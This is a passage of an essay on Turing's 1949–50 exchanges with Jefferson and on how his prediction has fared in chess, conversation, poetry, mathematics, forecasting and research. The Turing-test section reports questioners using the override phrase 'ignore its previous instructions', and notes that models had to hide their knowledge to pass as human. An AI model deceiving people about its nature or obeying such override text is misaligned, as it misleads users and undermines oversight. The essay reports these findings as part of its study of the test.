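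They don't support his statement that Turing and Jefferson had no exchange that day. Turing explained that a machine that reached a contradiction could retrace its steps. Jefferson thought this counted against the machine, and asked whether human beings did that kind of thing. Turing said mathematicians did, and there was a murmur about whether mathematicians were human beings.

The December meeting is less well documented. Jules Bogue, an industrialist and neighbour of Newman's, wrote in a Christmas card of "an amusing evening discussion" a few days earlier with Turing, Newman, Polanyi, Jefferson and others. Jefferson remembered that Turing came to his house after a philosophy meeting and cycled home past midnight in winter rain. Gonçalves infers that both accounts describe the same evening, and that Jefferson then drew Turing's attention to the Lister Oration. This is plausible, but no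 record of the conversation survives. Turing's copy of the oration has pencil marks beside two passages, the demand for a sonnet and the account of Descartes's test.

### From chess to conversation

Turing's 1948 report ended with an imitation test based on chess, and his 1950 article proposed one based on conversation. Gonçalves argues that the disputes of 1949 caused the change. On his account, chess did not impress Polanyi, because a machine can play any game whose rules someone can specify, while Jefferson emphasised speech and demanded that a machine write a sonnet. Gonçalves concludes that Turing then chose a test that would impress such people.

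There is good evidence that Jefferson influenced Turing, who replied to him about sonnets in June, marked his copy of the oration, quoted it in the 1950 article and imagined an oral examination on a sonnet. The evidence for Polanyi's influence is weak, because the October minutes never mention chess. Gonçalves relies on Polanyi's 1958 book, but Polanyi cites the seminar there only for Turing's machine that adds Gödel sentences, then adds chess as a further example. Turing also didn't give up on chess, since he recommended trying both chess and English at the end of the 1950 article and returned to chess in 1953.

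Gonçalves also suggests why the imitation game begins with a man pretending to be a woman. He thinks Turing was answering Jefferson's remarks about sex hormones by showing that a player can imitate the behaviour without them. This is ingenious, but Turing marked neither the passage on hormones nor the one on tortoises, and parlour games of the period are a simpler source.

Hodges, in *Discussion on the Mind and the Computing Machine, 27 October 1949*, calls the seminar one stimulus for Turing's 1950 article. Jonathan Swinton, in *Manchester minds and MIT ones*, suspects one participant's obtuseness provoked Turing into writing it, but admits little is known about the seminar's effect.

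### Whether a good viva shows feeling

In the 1950 article, Turing answered Jefferson by asking how anyone could know that a machine had feelings. On the most extreme view, a person would have to be the machine to be sure that it thinks, and would likewise have to be another man to be sure that he thinks. This is solipsism, the position that one can be sure only of one's own mind. Turing wrote that people avoid arguing about it through "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he expected Jefferson to accept the imitation game rather than become a solipsist.

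Mays, who had attended the October seminar, objected that Jefferson could refuse both. People know their own feelings directly and other people's indirectly, and they don't need certainty about either. This seems right. A man has good reason to think his neighbour feels pain, because the neighbour has similar nerves and cries out in similar situations. A computer has no such nerves, so he can doubt that it feels pain without doubting that his neighbour does.

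Turing's better answer was the viva voce, an oral examination that tests whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". His imaginary machine has written a sonnet that begins with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. He suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants that comparison. When he points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind being compared to it, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

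Mays thought this was irrelevant, because a bank of relays or a regiment of monkeys at typewriters might produce the same behaviour without feeling. The monkeys are a poor example, because they might type one sonnet by luck but wouldn't go on to explain its metre. Sustained answers rule out both luck and a recording, which Turing took to be the kind of "easy contrivance" Jefferson meant. They don't rule out a machine that understands the poem and feels nothing. According to Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, the physicist Donald MacKay had made a similar distinction on BBC radio in June 1950, when he said it was not difficult to design a computer that "appears to think".

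Language models make the difficulty much worse because they learn to predict text from a huge amount of human writing, much of it by people describing love and grief. A model can therefore describe grief well whether or not it has ever felt any. As an invented example, someone might think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has feelings. If a model with feelings would describe grief convincingly 95 per cent of the time, and one without feelings 90 per cent of the time, a convincing description would raise that chance only to 10.5 per cent. If a model without feelings would manage it just 1 per cent of the time, the same description would raise the chance to 91 per cent. Training on human writing matters so much because it makes a convincing description likely even from a model without feelings. A model's denial that it has feelings is weak evidence too, since its developers may have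 trained it to say so.

One reply is to compare a model's reports about itself with what is happening inside it. Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic tried this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He planted concepts in the internal activity of Anthropic's models and asked whether they noticed anything. The best model detected and named the planted concept about 20 per cent of the time. It could do so before the concept had affected anything it wrote, so it was not simply reading its own words. Some of a model's reports about itself therefore depend on its internal state, and copying from human writing can't fully explain them. This matters for Jefferson's objection because he cared about what caused the sonnet as well as how good it was. But noticing a planted concept is very different from feeling grief, and Lindsey did not claim that the models were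 conscious.

Turing could also reply that he designed the viva to test understanding. He wrote that there was a "mystery about consciousness", but that nobody had to solve it before deciding whether machines could do well in the imitation game. The objection about training is weaker against the viva, because an examiner can ask about a poem the machine has just written, and no earlier human writing contains the answers.

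## How the prediction has fared, field by field

For most of its history, Turing's prediction looked too optimistic. Andrew Hodges called it "doubtful" whether anyone had made real progress towards artificial intelligence, on a page about the Turing test in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook that is undated but mentions a 2008 speech. In 2021 the Bank of England issued a £50 note with Turing's portrait and his remark about a foretaste and a shadow. The remark was a safe choice because almost anything computers did after 1949 would have made it true. The Bank left out the testable part, that machines would enter any intellectual field and compete there on equal terms.

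"Equal terms" could mean success under blind judging, in an open contest or in the market. Few fields have met all three.

### Chess

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. It was an open contest, in which everyone knew which player was the machine and both played by the same rules.

Deep Blue owed little to Turing's idea of a learning machine. It examined about 200 million positions a second and evaluated them using criteria its builders had largely worked out by hand. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind announced in 2017, came much closer to Turing's idea. It started with only the rules, learnt by playing against itself, and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. By then no human could compete on equal terms with a good chess program.

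The market has gone the other way. Players use programs constantly to prepare, but the public follows tournaments between people, who play much worse.

### Conversation

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen ran the three-party version of the imitation game. Each questioner had five minutes with a person and a machine on a split screen. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, and the analysis covered 1,023 games.

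Some of the language models received only brief instructions and background information. Others also had to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, served as a check that the questioners were paying attention.

| Machine | Games in which the questioner chose the machine | Games in which the questioner was right |
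|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

Turing forecast that by about 2000 questioners would identify the human correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met that mark about 25 years late, even without a persona. But the mark is not very demanding, since ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, missed it by only seven percentage points, and by less than three among participants recruited online. The result for GPT-4.5 with a persona is much stronger, since questioners picked it as the human far more often than they picked the actual human.

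The median game had only eight messages. Questioners made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 per cent. They were most often right when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Ignorance was also one of the better signs of a human, so a model had to hide much of its knowledge to pass. A machine that could compete with experts in every field would lose this game unless it did the same.

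Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, made the game harder by asking a machine to imitate a particular person. They gave a language model access to ten years of one researcher's private messages, and his friends and colleagues acted as questioners. When the machine and a friend both pretended to be the researcher, questioners chose the machine in 7 of 10 rounds. When the machine played against the researcher himself, they chose the researcher in 13 of 20.

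Neither result differs reliably from guessing. A fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten tosses about 17 per cent of the time. The players also had to discuss a set topic, such as how to save a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules discouraged the questions a suspicious friend would ask first, such as "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" Wellyanto and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely each was to have come from someone they knew. The machine imitations failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

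In *Passed the Turing Test*, Gonçalves (2024) concluded that language models pass the test, a year before Jones and Bergen did and without this kind of experiment. He thinks Turing cared most about whether a machine had learnt its abilities. In 1951 Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experience so that it grew into a planned form, and thought this almost as bad as hiding a man inside. In Gonçalves's view, ELIZA fails however many people it fools, while language models pass because they learn from data.

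This is a good reason to take the models more seriously than ELIZA. Gonçalves also argues that they don't just recite stored replies, because a machine would need an impossibly large store to hold one for every possible conversation. But Turing hoped that a machine would pick up human fallibility from its education, without special "coaching". The persona prompt is a form of coaching, and it roughly doubled GPT-4.5's success.

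So if "on equal terms" means being judged blind, machines have fulfilled the prediction for short conversations with strangers. Nobody has shown that they can do the same in a long examination "with no questions barred". Turing said in 1952 that this would take at least a century.

### Poetry

Jefferson had demanded a sonnet, and by 2024 a machine could write one in seconds. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery's *AI-generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably* (2024) compared poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer onwards, with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Each of 1,634 non-expert readers judged ten poems. They identified the source correctly 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and took the machine's poems for human work more often than they did the poets' own.

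In a second experiment, readers rated the machine's poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that the machine's poems were simpler, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. That makes the machine's win less impressive, because T. S. Eliot was not trying to be easy to follow on a first reading, and a judge who rewards ease will often prefer a lesser poem. Readers also gave lower ratings when told that a machine had written a poem, so a poem that does well under blind judging can do badly when readers know its source.

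Expert judges provide a better test. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked several language models and writers from graduate creative-writing programmes to write prose passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Expert and ordinary readers then compared the passages without knowing who had written them.

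When the models worked from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and lower values favour the human. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred its writing, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for fidelity to the author's style.

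This result satisfies the blind-judging reading of the prediction, with experts as judges, at least for short imitations. It is weaker evidence about literature as a whole, because a 450-word passage has no plot to sustain and the imitated authors had already done the hard work of inventing the styles. It also leaves open whether experts would prefer a machine's sonnets, since prose can succeed without metre. Cost matters for the market reading, and the extra training and the writing cost a median of $81 per author, a tiny fraction of what a professional writer would charge.

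Jefferson could accept all of this and still ask whether the machine felt anything.

### Mathematics

A year after the interview, Turing used the Manchester Mark 1 to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann had proposed in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread, so mathematicians cared a great deal whether he was right.

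In June 1950 the machine ran from three in the afternoon until eight the next morning, unusually long for it to stay in working order. Turing explained in his 1953 paper, *Some Calculations of the Riemann Zeta-Function*, that he had hoped to find a zero off the critical line, which would have disproved the Riemann hypothesis. He found none. Checking zeros one by one could never have proved the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many.

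In August 2026 Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

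The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis, that the code compiled, and that it proved this statement rather than a similar one. They also ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an invalid argument.

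*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's announcement, which describes what he and Claude each did. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that had worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the right place to try them in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." As an example, he cited Claude's suggestion of how long to make a chain of operations called theta lifts. The proof is based on an argument for a related problem that counts some zeros several times. There is no obvious way to do this with whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts.

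According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the result, unlike other recent ones, seemed to need the expertise of the person guiding Claude. That makes it weaker evidence for Turing's prediction than the headlines suggested, though a human colleague who had done what Claude did would certainly have been a co-author.

By coincidence, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced on the same day a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo considered the draft far from ready, and Torres (2026) writes in *No. 035* that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

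OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture is a cleaner test of what a machine can do alone. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is roughly that waves can focus very sharply but only briefly, so the focusing at a typical moment is much milder than at the worst one. It implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn through every direction.

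Mathematicians had already settled parts of the problem. Three proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and two proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's model proved local smoothing in every dimension on 18 October 2026, and a Lean version of the proof followed the next day. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) identifies an auxiliary differential equation as the main new ingredient.

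This fulfills the prediction if "equal terms" means an open contest, and in proving theorems the best machines have gone well beyond equal terms. The conjecture had been public for 35 years, so anyone could have tried it. Checking the proof in Lean also prevents biased judging, because the software applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof.

But mathematicians also explain the theorems they prove. One who had proved the Riemann hypothesis would expect to spend the next year giving lectures about it. Experts could make little of Alpöge's summary of the argument, and one told Quanta that it read "like it was written by an insane person". OpenAI called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. For now, people are doing most of the explaining, partly with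 AI.

In October 1949, Max Newman asked whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper, which seemed to need new ideas rather than rule-following. The mathematician Terence Tao gave a similar reason in March 2026 for valuing the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes him as expecting a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If Tao was right, a machine has now helped with the kind of work Newman had in mind, though Alpöge credits the human with the first connection and Claude with much of what followed.

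### Forecasting

Forecasting suits an open contest because forecasts can be checked against what happens. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026 in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and machines. No AI had won the cup before.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year before the spring round, they had led by about 20 points. Of all the results here, this one fits "equal terms" most literally. It also covers politics, economics, science and much else, but only through questions with definite answers.

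The bots can still be badly wrong. Asked how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within a 40-day window, Claude answered 0.05 per cent and called anything above 0.5 per cent "badly miscalibrated". According to Mowshowitz, its biggest error was failing to treat the question itself as evidence that a proof might already exist. One miss is weak evidence of a forecaster's general ability, and most people did not expect the proof either.

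### Music and research work

Machines can easily enter a field when entry costs almost nothing. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Deezer, October 2026) reported that the streaming service was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks drew only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Deezer had also found that up to 85 per cent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, inflated by bots or other tricks. If that still held, genuine plays of AI-generated tracks could have been as low as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams.

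Machine music therefore fails the market reading on Deezer, but the test is hardly fair. Deezer labels the tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so listeners mostly have to search for them. The tracks also compete with decades of famous recordings, and most new songs by unknown humans get few listeners too. A fairer comparison would put new human and machine tracks into the same recommendations without labels. The existing figures do show that upload counts are a poor measure of competition.

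Machines are further along in research work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how well the company's agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, did on work from its own researchers. In October the agents finished, unaided, 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

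A researcher who failed at more than half of such tasks would probably not keep the job, so the agents were not yet competing on equal terms across this work. They could still be worth using. If a researcher hands over ten three-hour tasks and the agents succeed at 46 per cent of them, she saves about 14 hours of work on average. Checking the results, at twenty minutes each, takes her a little over 3 hours. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which suggests that the company found the agents worth using. Employers can therefore start giving work to machines well before the machines could beat people in open competition.

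Researchers also chose which tasks to delegate. They may have kept the ones they expected the agents to fail, so the success rate across all their work could be lower.

### Every field at once

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is close to the stronger meaning of "any one of the fields", in which a single machine competes in all of them. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) said 2047.

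The institute's standard was higher than Turing's. A machine as good as an average solicitor competes with solicitors on equal terms, but the institute would not count it until it beat nine in ten of them. The same machine would also have to do this in every other profession on the list, so one difficult occupation could delay the date by decades. Both points suggest that machines would compete on equal terms in most fields earlier than these medians.

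The forecasters also answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results. Forecasts about mathematics had predicted much slower progress than occurred. According to Williams, superforecasters gave only a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. Tao had speculated about an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis in 2050. In the week before the proof appeared, forecasters on Metaculus still expected it around 2035.

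How much this should change the predicted dates for other work depends on why mathematics advanced so fast. A computer can check a proof, so a machine can make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to work for anything people can test definitively. Chess and much of programming can be tested this way, and so can forecasting, though the answers take months to arrive.

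In many professions, no program can check whether a decision was right, such as whether a divorce settlement was wise or whether a teacher should have let a lazy pupil fail. Williams thinks models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The results for prose count somewhat against this, because experts came to prefer a machine's writing even though no computer can check whether a paragraph is good. But writing 450 words in someone else's style is a small part of a writer's job, and planning a wedding also involves dealing with other people, such as caterers.
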